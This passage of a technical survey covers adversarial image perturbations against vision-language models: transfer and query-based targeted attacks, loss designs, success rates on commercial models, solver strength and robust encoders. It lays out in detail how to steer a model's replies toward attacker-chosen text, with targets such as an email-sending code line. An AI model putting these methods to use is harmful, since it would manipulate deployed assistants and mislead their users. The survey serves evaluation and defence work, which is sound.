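Text matching and image matching need gradients only through the surrogate, so PGD can solve them without querying the tested model. The target picture stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker doesn't need gradients through the image generator either. Reply matching depends on the tested model, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient of this loss from queries.

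The tests used ImageNet photographs, randomly chosen COCO captions as targets, and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The scores are cosine similarities between the model's reply and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

| Tested model | No attack | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then reply matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
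| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Image matching did better than text matching on every model except the surrogate, so choosing a loss by its surrogate score would have led an attacker to the weaker attack. On the surrogate, with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 50,000 photographs, text matching raised the similarity between image and target text from 0.142 to 0.570, while image matching raised it only to 0.302.

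The 0.483 for BLIP-2 should be read with caution because the paper prints the same text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2, to three decimals, for all five text encoders. One row may be a copying error. However, UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4 show the same ordering. Neither loss had much effect on LLaVA, where image matching changed the score by 0.012.

### Why the higher surrogate score transferred worse

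Zhao and colleagues suggest that text matching overfits to the surrogate, and their figures support this. On ViT-B/32, a generated picture of the target scored 0.313 against the target text, while the photograph perturbed by text matching scored 0.570. The solver must have found changes that raise this encoder's score without making the image resemble the target under other encoders. Image matching has a natural stopping point because it aims for the embedding of an actual picture, and its score of 0.302 is close to that picture's 0.313.

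They did not test the explanation directly. One could stop text matching at 0.30 on the surrogate and see whether the image then transfers as well as one from image matching. If it does, the problem is continuing text matching past that point. If it doesn't, the text embedding is a poor target from the start. That would fit another reason they give for avoiding it, which is that these models may treat a caption as an unordered bag of words.

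Later comparisons mostly favour image matching, but not by a wide margin. Cao and colleagues computed both losses with the tested model's own vision encoder, on 1,000 images at 8/255, and a GPT-4 judge counted only complete successes. Image matching had the higher success rate on all five models, for example 69.3% against 60.8% on BLIP-2. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test, also with shared encoders, 1,000 images and 8/255, in which each loss did better on three of six models.

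Image matching also depends on how accurately the generated picture depicts the target text. In one of InstructTA's failures, the target text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but the image generator drew three giraffes and one man. The attacked model's answer mentioned giraffes but left out the people.

### Estimating a gradient from replies

For reply matching, write $F(x)$ for the similarity between the tested model's reply and the target text. Zhao and colleagues estimate the gradient of $F$ by adding small random changes to the image and seeing how the score responds:

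$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[F(x + \sigma u_n) - F(x)\big] \, u_n$$

The $u_n$ are random directions with $\mathbb{E}[u u^\top] = I$, and σ sets the size of the change. If σ is small and $F$ is smooth, the bracket is approximately $\sigma \, u_n^\top \nabla F$. Dividing each term of the sum by σ then gives approximately $u_n u_n^\top \nabla F$, whose expectation is the gradient. A direction's weight is positive if it raises the score and negative if it lowers the score.

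The estimate is very noisy because Zhao and colleagues used only $N$ = 100 directions, while a 224 × 224 RGB image has $d$ = 150,528 values. With Gaussian directions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$, or 0.026, so nearly all of the step is in directions unrelated to the true gradient. They took eight steps, or about 800 queries per image if each step uses a fresh estimate.

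σ is also hard to choose. The estimate becomes exact as σ shrinks and $N$ grows, but only for a smooth function, and a text reply changes in discrete steps. If the perturbations are too small to alter any word, every $F(x+\sigma u_n)$ equals $F(x)$ and the estimate is zero, so σ has to be large enough to change the wording. If the model samples its replies, some of the differences in the bracket are sampling noise.

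Reply matching works poorly alone. In the InstructTA tests, it produced the target on 0 of 1,000 images with BLIP-2. Its best result was 8 of 1,000, on CogVLM, where the unaltered images scored 4. When the attack starts from a clean photograph, nearly every reply describes the original object, so the differences between replies carry little information about the target. Starting from the result of image matching should help, because some replies are then already closer in meaning to the target.

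Img2Prompt doesn't fit this account. Image matching barely raised the score of its replies (from 0.461 to 0.476), but the queries that followed raised it to 0.791, the largest gain of all. The gains from reply matching may also be somewhat overstated, since the attack optimises a CLIP text similarity and the test measures the same kind of similarity. On LLaVA, though, the score rose by 0.12 to 0.16 with each of the five encoders, so the attack did not just exploit one of them.

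Zhao and colleagues also split a budget of 8/255 between transfer and queries, with $\varepsilon_t$ for image matching, $\varepsilon_q$ for reply matching, and $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_q = 8/255$. On UniDiffuser, a mixture did better than using the whole budget for either one. In another version, image matching used the full 8/255, and the query steps then adjusted the perturbation while keeping the total within 8/255.

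Splitting the perturbation budget between the two stages is part of the solver, because the sum of the two perturbations can never exceed 8/255, and every image allowed with a split is also allowed without one. A specification should give the number of queries and a single limit on the total change. Code that limits each stage to 8/255 without clipping the sum allows a total change of up to 16/255.

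### Using the question

BLIP-2's connector, the Q-Former, condenses the encoder's patch tokens into 32 vectors. In the later InstructBLIP model, the Q-Former also takes the user's question as input and extracts the features most relevant to it. An attack that matches only the encoder's output may therefore use its perturbation budget on features that the connector drops.

InstructTA tries to repair this by matching the connector's output, written $c(x, p)$ for image $x$ and question $p$. The attacker does not know the real question, so GPT-4 guesses one from the target text and rephrases it into a set $Q$ of ten:

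$$\min_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_i, p_j \in Q} \big\| c(x+\delta_x, p_i) - c(G(\hat{y}), p_j) \big\|_2^2 \; - \; \cos\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x), \psi(\hat{y})\big)$$

The last term is ordinary text matching. The attack is grey-box, since the attacker knows which vision encoder the tested model uses. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the reply and the target describe the same things. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 519 of 1,000 images with BLIP-2, compared with 414 for image matching. On InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which use the same encoder as BLIP-2, it succeeded on 300 and 164. For CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter, only the text-matching term used the tested model's encoder, and the counts were 103, 41 and 37.

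The question itself probably doesn't explain the gain. On BLIP-2, matching the connector's output with a single guessed question succeeded 32.4% of the time. Adding the rephrasings raised this to 47.2%, and adding text matching instead raised it to 50.4%. With both, the rate was 51.9%, so each addition contributes little once the other is present. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the questions, so that the real question no longer belonged to the target answer, the success count rose from 519 to 561. All eleven questions in the test ask for some kind of description, which may be why the attacker's guess matters so little.

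### Pushing away from the original

An image can move towards the target and still keep its old content. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the target was a dog lying on a bed, and GPT-4 described a small dog asleep on the cushion of a mosaic bench, which was in the original photograph. Contrastive losses are meant to prevent such blends by pulling the image towards the target, used as a positive example, and pushing it away from the original, used as a negative example.

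Cao and colleagues do this with the 32 output vectors $q_i$ of a Q-Former. Let $s$ be the highest cosine between any of these vectors and the target text, and $s_0$ the highest cosine with a caption of the original image. The loss is:

$$L = \gamma \max(s_0 - s, \, 0) - s$$

With γ = 1, $s_0$ = 0.30 and $s$ = 0.20, the loss is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. While $s_0$, the similarity to the original caption, is higher than $s$, the similarity to the target, raising $s$ reduces the loss twice as much as lowering $s_0$ by the same amount. Once $s$ exceeds $s_0$, the negative term becomes zero and the solver only raises $s$. In the paper's tests on open models, similarity to the target was lowest without the negative term and generally highest at γ = 1.

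Taking the best of 32 vectors, instead of using one summary vector, lets the target appear in part of the representation. Cao and colleagues add a loss on the Q-Former's text generation and another on its prediction of whether the image and text match. The generation loss contributed most. They hope the perturbation will not depend on a particular language model, so they use a Q-Former from an early stage of training, before it was fitted to one.

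On 1,000 images at 8/255, with the judge counting only complete successes, this attack had a success rate of 87.4% on BLIP-2 and 51.9% on LLaVA. It beat the best earlier attack by 6 to 13 percentage points on the three models with a Q-Former, but by only 2.4 points on LLaVA and 6.2 on LLaVA-NeXT, which use other connectors. Matching after the connector therefore helps most when the tested model has a similar connector. It helps a little with other connectors, perhaps because the extra losses draw on what the Q-Former learned from its image–text training.

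### Editing one object

Some attackers want to change one fact in the model's description of an image without changing the rest. A loss based on matching a caption of the whole image is poorly suited to this, because it doesn't penalise changes to the background.

Cao and colleagues let the three Q-Former vectors closest to the target change freely and penalise changes to the other 29. In their question-answering test on BLIP-2, with 1,065 images at 8/255, Chain of Attack preserved only 60.9% of the answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues' attack preserved 80.6% without the penalty and 85.2% with it, so most of the improvement comes from matching after the connector. The success rate for the false answer was about 83% with or without the penalty. Cao and colleagues state that these attacks use only the connector losses, but the weight they list would leave only the encoder loss,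 so this setting is worth checking before repeating the test.

Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, build the preservation into the target picture. A segmentation model finds the object, such as a stop sign, and an inpainting model replaces it with another, such as a speed limit sign. This gives an edited picture $x_e$ with the same background. With $h$ for the encoder's patch tokens, the loss is:

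$$L = \|h(x+\delta_x) - h(x_e)\| - \mu \, \|h(x+\delta_x) - h(x)\|$$

The second term pushes the image away from the original, including its background, which the attacker wants to keep. The original and edited pictures have the same background, so with μ = 0.3 the pull towards the edited picture outweighs the push there. With μ above 1, the loss would reward damaging the background.

The test on LLaVA-1.5 used 100 images and 1,001 questions, about half of which should keep their answers. The score is the share of questions where the model's answer under attack is at least as close to an answer for the edited picture as to one for the original. With closeness measured by word overlap and a majority vote over reference answers from five models, ordinary text matching scored 60.7% at a budget of 16/255. Matching the edited picture instead, with the same solver, scored 62.5%, and the full loss,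 which also rotates, flips and resizes the images at random, scored 76.8%. At 8/255, matching the edited picture alone scored lower than text matching (50.5% against 55.3%).

The edited picture therefore helped only with the better loss or the random transformations, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The score also combines questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should stay the same, so it can't show how well the attack preserved the latter. GPT-4o was not a target of the attack and appears in the results only as one of the five sources of reference answers.

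### Combining text, pictures and several surrogates

Text matching has a clean target but transfers poorly, and image matching brings in details that the target text never mentioned. Huang, Luo and colleagues, in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, combine the two. If $g_I$ and $g_T$ are the gradients of the image-matching and text-matching losses, and their inner product is negative, they remove the part of $g_I$ that opposes $g_T$:

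$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{\langle g_I, g_T \rangle}{\|g_T\|^2} \, g_T$$

They then step along $0.7 g_I' + 0.3 g_T$. For example, if $g_T$ = (1, 0) and $g_I$ = (−1, 2), the plain weighted sum is (−0.4, 1.4), which worsens the text match, while the corrected sum is (0.3, 1.4), which improves it.

The two gradients conflicted on 15.5% of 200 images at the first step and on 83.5% at step 299. Huang and colleagues take this as direct evidence that irrelevant details in the generated pictures harm the attack, but a simpler explanation is that the solver was converging. At the optimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions. Conflict would therefore grow during convergence for almost any pair of losses, including two good ones.

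On GPT-4o at a budget of 16/255, with a GPT-4o judge and a cut-off of 0.3, text matching alone succeeded 74% of the time, image matching alone 82%, the plain sum of the two 92% and the corrected sum 96%. The paper reports a sample of 200 images, but every success rate in it is a multiple of 2%, which would be very unlikely with 200 images and is what a sample of 50 would always give. If the sample was 50, the corrected sum beat the plain sum by only two images, so the evidence for the correction is weaker than the evidence for using both targets.

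*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduces M-Attack, an image-matching baseline that compares random crops of the attacked image with the target picture on several surrogate models at once. Because the perturbation has to work for many crops and encoders, it can rely less on the peculiarities of any one crop or encoder.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, take this further with O-Attack. They noticed that an encoder's last layer is not always the one most similar to the encoders of other models, so their loss matches the embeddings from several late layers. For each surrogate and crop, it computes how close the attacked image is to the target picture, and how much closer it is to the target's caption than to the original's. It then rewards a high average and penalises variance:

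$$L = -\mu_v + \lambda_v \sigma_v^2 + \alpha\big(-\mu_t + \lambda_t \sigma_t^2\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of these scores, for pictures ($v$) and captions ($t$). Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two surrogates and another scores 0.5 on both. Their averages are equal, but their variances are 0.16 and 0, so the loss prefers the second. This is a sensible guard against the overfitting that Zhao and colleagues described, since a very high score on one surrogate no longer makes up for a low score on another.

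### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Attackers can also train a network to produce perturbations instead of running a solver for every image. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues) uses the 400-million-image LAION collection to train a network that accepts any picture as the target. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses image matching on CLIP models to train a small language model to turn a written instruction into a perturbation that works across many photographs. The paper compares this method with earlier attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in percent. For methods with several versions, it shows the version with several surrogates or the strongest one.

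| Tested model | Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack | AnyAttack | DarkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 87 | 56 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 86 | 60 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 89 | 59 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 63 | 53 | 58.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2 | 77 | 44 | 63.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2 | 69 | 46 | 60.6 |

The older attacks' rates are whole percentages and DarkLLM's are multiples of 1/99, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The cut-off $c$ must be fairly low. If 60% of outputs score at least $c$, the average score is at least $0.6c$. AnyAttack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-4o with an average similarity of 0.22, so $c$ cannot be much above 0.37, and many of these successes may be loose matches.

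M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 43% or 65% with one surrogate to 86% with several. Zhao and colleagues' attack stayed at 2% even with several surrogates, so M-Attack's random crops seem to matter at least as much as the number of surrogates.

Nie and colleagues used a stricter test on 24 models, with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each model described both the attacked image and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. The last column gives O-Attack's results at half the budget. These rates are again whole numbers, so the sample was probably smaller, at about 100 images.

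| Tested model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | O-Attack | O-Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2.3% | 29.1% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.8% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7% | 38.2% | 80.9% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.7% | 40.9% | 83.2% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 49.5% | 79.7% | 25% |

O-Attack used the same three surrogates as M-Attack, so its better rates come from the loss and the solver. O-Attack also uses captions and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the attack, so the late layers alone do not explain the improvement. Its lowest rate among the 24 models was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0.

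The perturbations also disrupted answers to specific questions. In a test with 300 source images, average accuracy over six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help, which is unsurprising because the image embedding is already wrong when the reasoning begins. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, a difference that could be chance in a sample of about 100.

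M-Attack's rates are probably lower here because the cut-off is higher and the models are newer. The cut-off cannot explain the whole drop, because average similarity, which does not depend on a cut-off, was also lower, at 0.33 for GPT 5.4 in this test compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o in Sun and colleagues' test.

### When transfer fails

The same attack can look devastating in one paper and useless in another.

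| Attack | A high result | A low result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' transfer attack | 69.3% on BLIP-2 (8/255, GPT-4 judge, complete successes, 1,000 images; Cao and colleagues) | 0% to 6% on BLIP-2 (16/255, GPT-4o judge, cut-off 0.3, probably 50 images; Huang and colleagues) |
| Chain of Attack | 74.5% on BLIP-2 (8/255, GPT-4 judge, complete successes, 1,000 images; Cao and colleagues) | 0.6% on LLaVA v1.6 (16/255, language-model judge, cut-off 0.5, 1,000 images; Nie and colleagues) |
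| M-Attack | 84% on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA (16/255, GPT-4o judge, cut-off 0.3, probably 50 images; Huang and colleagues) | 1.0% on LLaVA-1.5 (8/255, GPT-4 yes-or-no judge, 1,000 images; InstructTA) |
| AnyAttack | 60% on GPT-4o (16/255, cut-off below about 0.37, about 100 images; Sun and colleagues) | 2.3% on GPT 5.4 (16/255, language-model judge, cut-off 0.5, 1,000 images; Nie and colleagues) |

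The first row is the most instructive because the low result came despite twice the perturbation budget and a more lenient test. Cao and colleagues computed the perturbation on BLIP-2's own vision encoder, whereas Huang and colleagues used CLIP models that BLIP-2 does not contain. Much of what papers report as black-box success on open models is grey-box success. Testers measuring transfer should use surrogates that share no weights with the tested model.

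Sun and colleagues tested four versions of AnyAttack in one paper. The weakest succeeded on 4% to 8% of images and the strongest on 44% to 60%, so a report has to name the exact version. The two M-Attack results used different limits, targets and judges, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

Changing a single fact seems to transfer much less well to commercial models. Cao and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 and Gemini-2.5 give a chosen false answer about each of 500 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and counted only answers that matched the target. Their two variants succeeded 15.0% and 16.6% of the time on GPT-4, and 10.6% and 8.2% on Gemini-2.5. Text matching did slightly better than image matching in this test (10.4% against 8.0% on GPT-4), perhaps because a picture generated from a short answer looks nothing like the original scene.

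Ordinary image processing can also undo much of the effect. JPEG compression cut the success rate of the same false-answer attack from 83.3% to 22.2% on BLIP-2 and from 65.5% to 13.7% on LLaVA. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model cut it to 6.9% and 5.8%, respectively. These perturbations were not optimised to survive compression, so an attacker who includes it in the optimisation might do better.

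### Why a description transfers more easily than an exact string

Vision encoders learn from broadly similar collections of images and captions, and they must all place pictures of beaches near each other in feature space. A perturbation that gives a photograph the features of a beach on several surrogate encoders therefore has a fair chance of doing so on another encoder. The tested model's language model then generates a description from those features. The attacker does not need to predict the exact wording, because a judge accepts any wording that conveys the target meaning.

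Producing an exact string depends on parts of the model that the attacker can't infer from the surrogate's embedding, including the language model, the tokenizer, any hidden instructions, and the narrow margins between a word and its synonyms. Every token must also transfer. If each token of a twelve-token target had an 80% chance of remaining the model's most likely token, independently of the others, the whole string would appear 7% of the time. A description can lose several words and still count as a success.

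*VisInject* changed most answers but almost never produced the target phrase, which gives a rough idea of the difference between changing an answer and steering it to a chosen target. Its targets were also phrases like "card number", which are hard to show in a picture.

Nearly all the high transfer rates above are for everyday scenes from COCO, such as people playing frisbee or a train on a track. Image generators draw these well, and CLIP's training captions describe many similar scenes. A claim about a vaccine's side effects or an instruction to visit a website has no obvious picture, so the 77.2% on GPT 5.4 is weak evidence of how often an attacker could make the model write such text. A test of this would need to state such targets word for word and count outputs that express the meaning separately from outputs that contain the exact text.

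## Solving the problem and checking that the attack was strong enough

Once a tester has chosen the goal, the limits and the loss, a solver searches the allowed images for the one with the best loss. Nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network, so solvers return the best image they find. If the solver is weak, the model looks more robust than it is.

### PGD on one pixel

PGD searches in small steps. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, its allowed values run from 92 to 108. If the step size is 4 and the gradient stays positive, meaning that a brighter pixel raises the loss, the first step takes the value to 104 and the second to 108. The third takes it to 112, which is outside the budget, so the code returns it to 108, the nearest allowed value. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back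 down to 104.

PGD does this for every value of the image at once:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, p; y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ projects the result back onto the allowed set. A targeted attack uses $\hat{y}$ instead of $y$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss.

PGD uses the gradient's sign for the same reason as the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an L∞ limit, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so every value should move by the full α, however small its gradient.

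Suppose one value has a gradient of 3 and 1,000 others have gradients of 0.1. With α = 4, the sign step raises the loss by about 412 (3 × 4 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 4). A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 4, raises it by only about 25 because it barely changes the other 1,000 values. Under an L2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

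A fixed step size is a compromise, though. Starting from 100 with steps of 4, the pixel can only take the values 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108. If the loss is highest at 102, PGD jumps back and forth between 100 and 104. Steps of 0.5 could reach 102, but ten of them would move the pixel no further than 105, so a short run could not use the whole budget.

### How APGD adapts the step size

Croce and Hein designed APGD, the solver in many of the tests above, to adjust the step size automatically. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains, APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It divides the run into an exploration phase with large steps and an exploitation phase with smaller ones. At set points, it checks whether recent steps have raised the loss often enough. If they haven't, it halves the step and returns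 to the best image so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous one (momentum), which reduces jumping back and forth between steps. The user sets only the number of iterations.

In Croce and Hein's comparison, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off quickly, while APGD kept raising the loss and lowering the classifier's accuracy. If the loss stops rising under fixed-step PGD, the step size may therefore be the cause, and a stronger attack may still be possible.

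APGD adjusts its step-size schedule to the total number of iterations. A complete 100-iteration run therefore ends with small steps, while a 1,000-iteration run is still taking larger ones at its 100th iteration. To find out whether more iterations help, a tester has to start a new run for each total.

Even with APGD, the initial step size is worth reporting. Schlarmann and Hein reduced it from 2ε to ε because this made their attack stronger, and Schlarmann and colleagues kept the change in their later work.

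### Keeping pixels inside the budget with a sigmoid

In their VMA attack, Wang and colleagues replace both the sign step and the projection. The solver changes an unrestricted number $z$ for each pixel value, and a formula turns $z$ into an allowed value:

$$x' = a + \sigma(z)\,(b - a), \qquad a = \max(x - \varepsilon, 0), \quad b = \min(x + \varepsilon, 1), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

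For the pixel in the example, $a$ is 92 and $b$ is 108 on the 0-to-255 scale. Setting $z$ to 0 gives 100, setting it to 2 gives 106.1, and setting it to 5 gives 107.9. No $z$ takes the pixel outside its range, so the code needs no projection. Wang and colleagues optimise $z$ with Adam, a common method for training neural networks. Adam averages each value's recent gradients and divides its step by their typical size.

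This change of variables slows the optimisation near the limits of the allowed range. At $z$ = 5, the pixel responds to a small change in $z$ about 38 times less than at $z$ = 0, so it is slow to move back, although Adam partly compensates. White pixels, which would be most of a scanned page, never move if they start at their original value. That value, 255, is the upper limit of their allowed range of 247 to 255, so it corresponds to an infinite $z$, where the gradient is zero. The code therefore has to start these pixels slightly inside the range.

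Wang and colleagues turned to this method because PGD had failed to produce exact outputs on LLaVA. They report the failure in one sentence, without a success rate, and attribute it to local optima and to "gradient discontinuities" from the projection. The second explanation is doubtful because PGD computes the gradient before projecting, so the projection does not affect the loss gradient at that point.

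The tests of VMA covered every combination of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts on each model. Under the loose criterion described earlier, the average success rate was 94.4% on LLaVA, 89.8% on DeepSeek-VL, and 89.4% on both Qwen2-VL and Phi-3. The printed results for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, so one row may contain a copying error.

Other researchers have succeeded with PGD-type solvers. Schlarmann and colleagues used APGD to force LLaVA-1.5 to produce exact outputs, and succeeded in all 150 attempts with a budget of only 2/255. Plain PGD also worked more than half the time on the same model in the Attention Hijacking experiments, though with a larger budget. The failure Wang and colleagues saw with PGD probably came from their settings.

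### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, because anyone can give the altered image to the model and see the wrong output. But a solver using a particular loss may miss a damaging image that exists within the budget, so a failed attack cannot prove robustness. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under the best possible attack.

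This upper limit can be very loose. In Schlarmann and Hein's runs at 1/255, increasing the number of iterations from 10 to 5,000 lowered the untargeted CIDEr score from 38.6 to 7.5 and raised targeted success from 0% to 83%. Their main tests used 500 iterations, the most they could feasibly run, but targeted success on this sample was only 56% at that number.

Schlarmann and colleagues found a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5, using six target texts with 25 images each. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack produced the exact target text in 59.3% of cases after 500 iterations and in all cases after 10,000. The 500-iteration runs succeeded on all 25 images for "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore", but on only 7 (28%) for a line of code that sends an email, so the measured success rate depended on the target text as well as the number of iterations.

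At a budget of 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for every image and target. An iteration count that is enough at one budget can therefore be much too small at a lower one, so the tester should check the count at the smallest budget in the report.

Some losses need far fewer steps. With the encoder loss from *VEAttack*, 10 steps cut performance by 84.4%, and 50 steps did about as well as 100. But this plateau shows only that more steps with the same loss would add little, and on VQAv2 the runs using a likelihood loss still did far more damage.

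### Combining several attacks

Different attacks fail on different images. For example, if attack A succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 of five, and attack B on images 3, 4 and 5, each has a success rate of 60%, but together they succeed on all five. An attack ensemble runs several attacks and keeps the most damaging result for each image.

Picking the best of several attacks is a fair test if the attacker has a copy of the model and can see which attack worked. A transfer attacker who gets only one try cannot choose this way. If a tester picks the best of four transferred images by looking at the tested model's replies, the test effectively gives the attacker four queries.

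AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, consists of APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that succeeds), and Square Attack (which uses no gradients). Square Attack is a useful check because it can still work when the gradients are zero or misleading. If it succeeds more often than the gradient-based attacks, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

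For models that write text, Schlarmann and colleagues use a staged ensemble of attacks. They first run 100 APGD iterations at half precision for each reference answer. They then do the final run, at single precision, only on the images for which all the earlier runs failed.

On OpenFlamingo with FARE, this staged attack lowered the CIDEr score to 30.4 at 2/255, compared with 67.9 for the single attack from 2023. The staged attack was also far more damaging than the older attack at twice the budget, 4/255, where the score was 55.6. The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes, because the slow final run only processed images on which the faster runs had failed.

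Malik and colleagues used a similar ensemble in June 2026 to test LLaVA with various encoders. Sim-CLIP is another robust version of CLIP. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-L were trained on adversarial images from a very large web collection. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The single attack is APGD against one reference answer, with 100 iterations at half precision.

| Encoder | No attack | Single attack | Ensemble |
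|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 26.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 67.1% | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.1% | 36.1% | 21.8% |
| AdvXL-H | 65.8% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.4% | 45.3% | 37.6% |

The original CLIP seems to keep about a third of its accuracy under the single attack, but the ensemble reduces it to zero. The single attack also hides differences between defences, with FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-H within one percentage point of each other. Under the ensemble, FARE and AdvXL-H are 11 points apart.

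### Half and single precision

Half precision stores each number in 16 bits and single precision in 32. Half precision is faster and needs less memory, but it rounds more coarsely, so the attack may not get a useful gradient.

Half-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Code that computes probabilities in this format rounds 0.9998 to exactly 1, so a correct token's gradient entry becomes zero instead of −0.0002. In single precision, only probabilities above about 0.99999997 round to 1.

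If the code also stores the image in half precision, rounding can erase small attack steps. In the brighter half of the pixel range, half-precision values are about an eighth of a brightness level apart, so changes smaller than about a sixteenth of a level, which can include APGD's last steps, have no effect on those pixels.

Schlarmann and colleagues therefore use half precision for the easy images and single precision only for the hard ones. However, precision cannot explain why the staged attack beat the older one, because the older one ran entirely at single precision. The gain must come from the other changes, such as the extra captions and the restart from the best perturbation.

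An adversarial image that works in half precision may fail in single precision, since rounding can change which token is most likely. The tester should score the saved images again at the precision the deployed model uses.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results would be impossible with a perfect solver, so they reveal a weak attack without the need to run a stronger one. For instance, a larger budget should never increase the model's accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' single-attack test, the accuracy of LLaVA with the original CLIP on TextVQA was 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. This rise is tiny, but it means the solver missed more effective adversarial images at the larger budget. The ensemble reduced accuracy at 8/255 to zero.

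An attack computed on the tested model should also do at least as much damage as one transferred from another model under the same budget. In *VEAttack*'s tests at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE had a CIDEr score of 48.6 when the perturbations were computed on FARE itself, but only 25.1 when they were computed on TeCoA, a different robust encoder. The TeCoA perturbations were within the budget, so the direct attack had failed to find much more damaging ones. For OpenFlamingo with FARE, the scores were 36.4 and 22.6.

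*VEAttack* presents this as an example of a general rule that images computed on robust encoders transfer better. The rule may be true, but it does not explain why an attack that used FARE's own gradients did worse than one that did not.

The choice of surrogate can make a defence look better than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, using a perturbation budget of 4/255, and tested them on LLaVA. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 with the original CLIP. With FARE as its encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the adversarial images, slightly higher than its 102.4 on a larger set of clean images. They concluded that transfer attacks no longer work against robust encoders.

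*VEAttack*'s results limit that conclusion to surrogates with an ordinary encoder. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE scored 100.4 on images computed on the original CLIP, but only 25.1 on images computed on TeCoA. TeCoA and FARE both started from CLIP's weights, which probably helps the transfer, but an attacker can download TeCoA as easily as CLIP.

### The same attack inside training

Adversarial training, the min–max problem of Mądry and colleagues, uses the attack as its inner step. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE this way. With $\varphi_0$ for the original CLIP encoder and φ for the new one, the problem is:

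$$\min_{\varphi} \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\|\varphi(x_i + \delta) - \varphi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The inner maximisation used 10 PGD steps of size 1/255. Training ran for two epochs on ImageNet without labels and used about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original CLIP.

The allowed perturbations include δ = 0, so a small loss also keeps the embedding of a clean image close to its original value. FARE can therefore replace CLIP inside LLaVA without retraining the language model. TeCoA's training uses the cosines between the embeddings of images and ImageNet class names, so it does not constrain the length of the image embedding. On clean images, the average squared distance from CLIP's embedding was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, it was 81.9 for FARE and 903.8 for CLIP itself.

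The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 under the staged attack, using the version of FARE trained at 4/255.

| Test | Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| VQAv2, accuracy | CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | FARE | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

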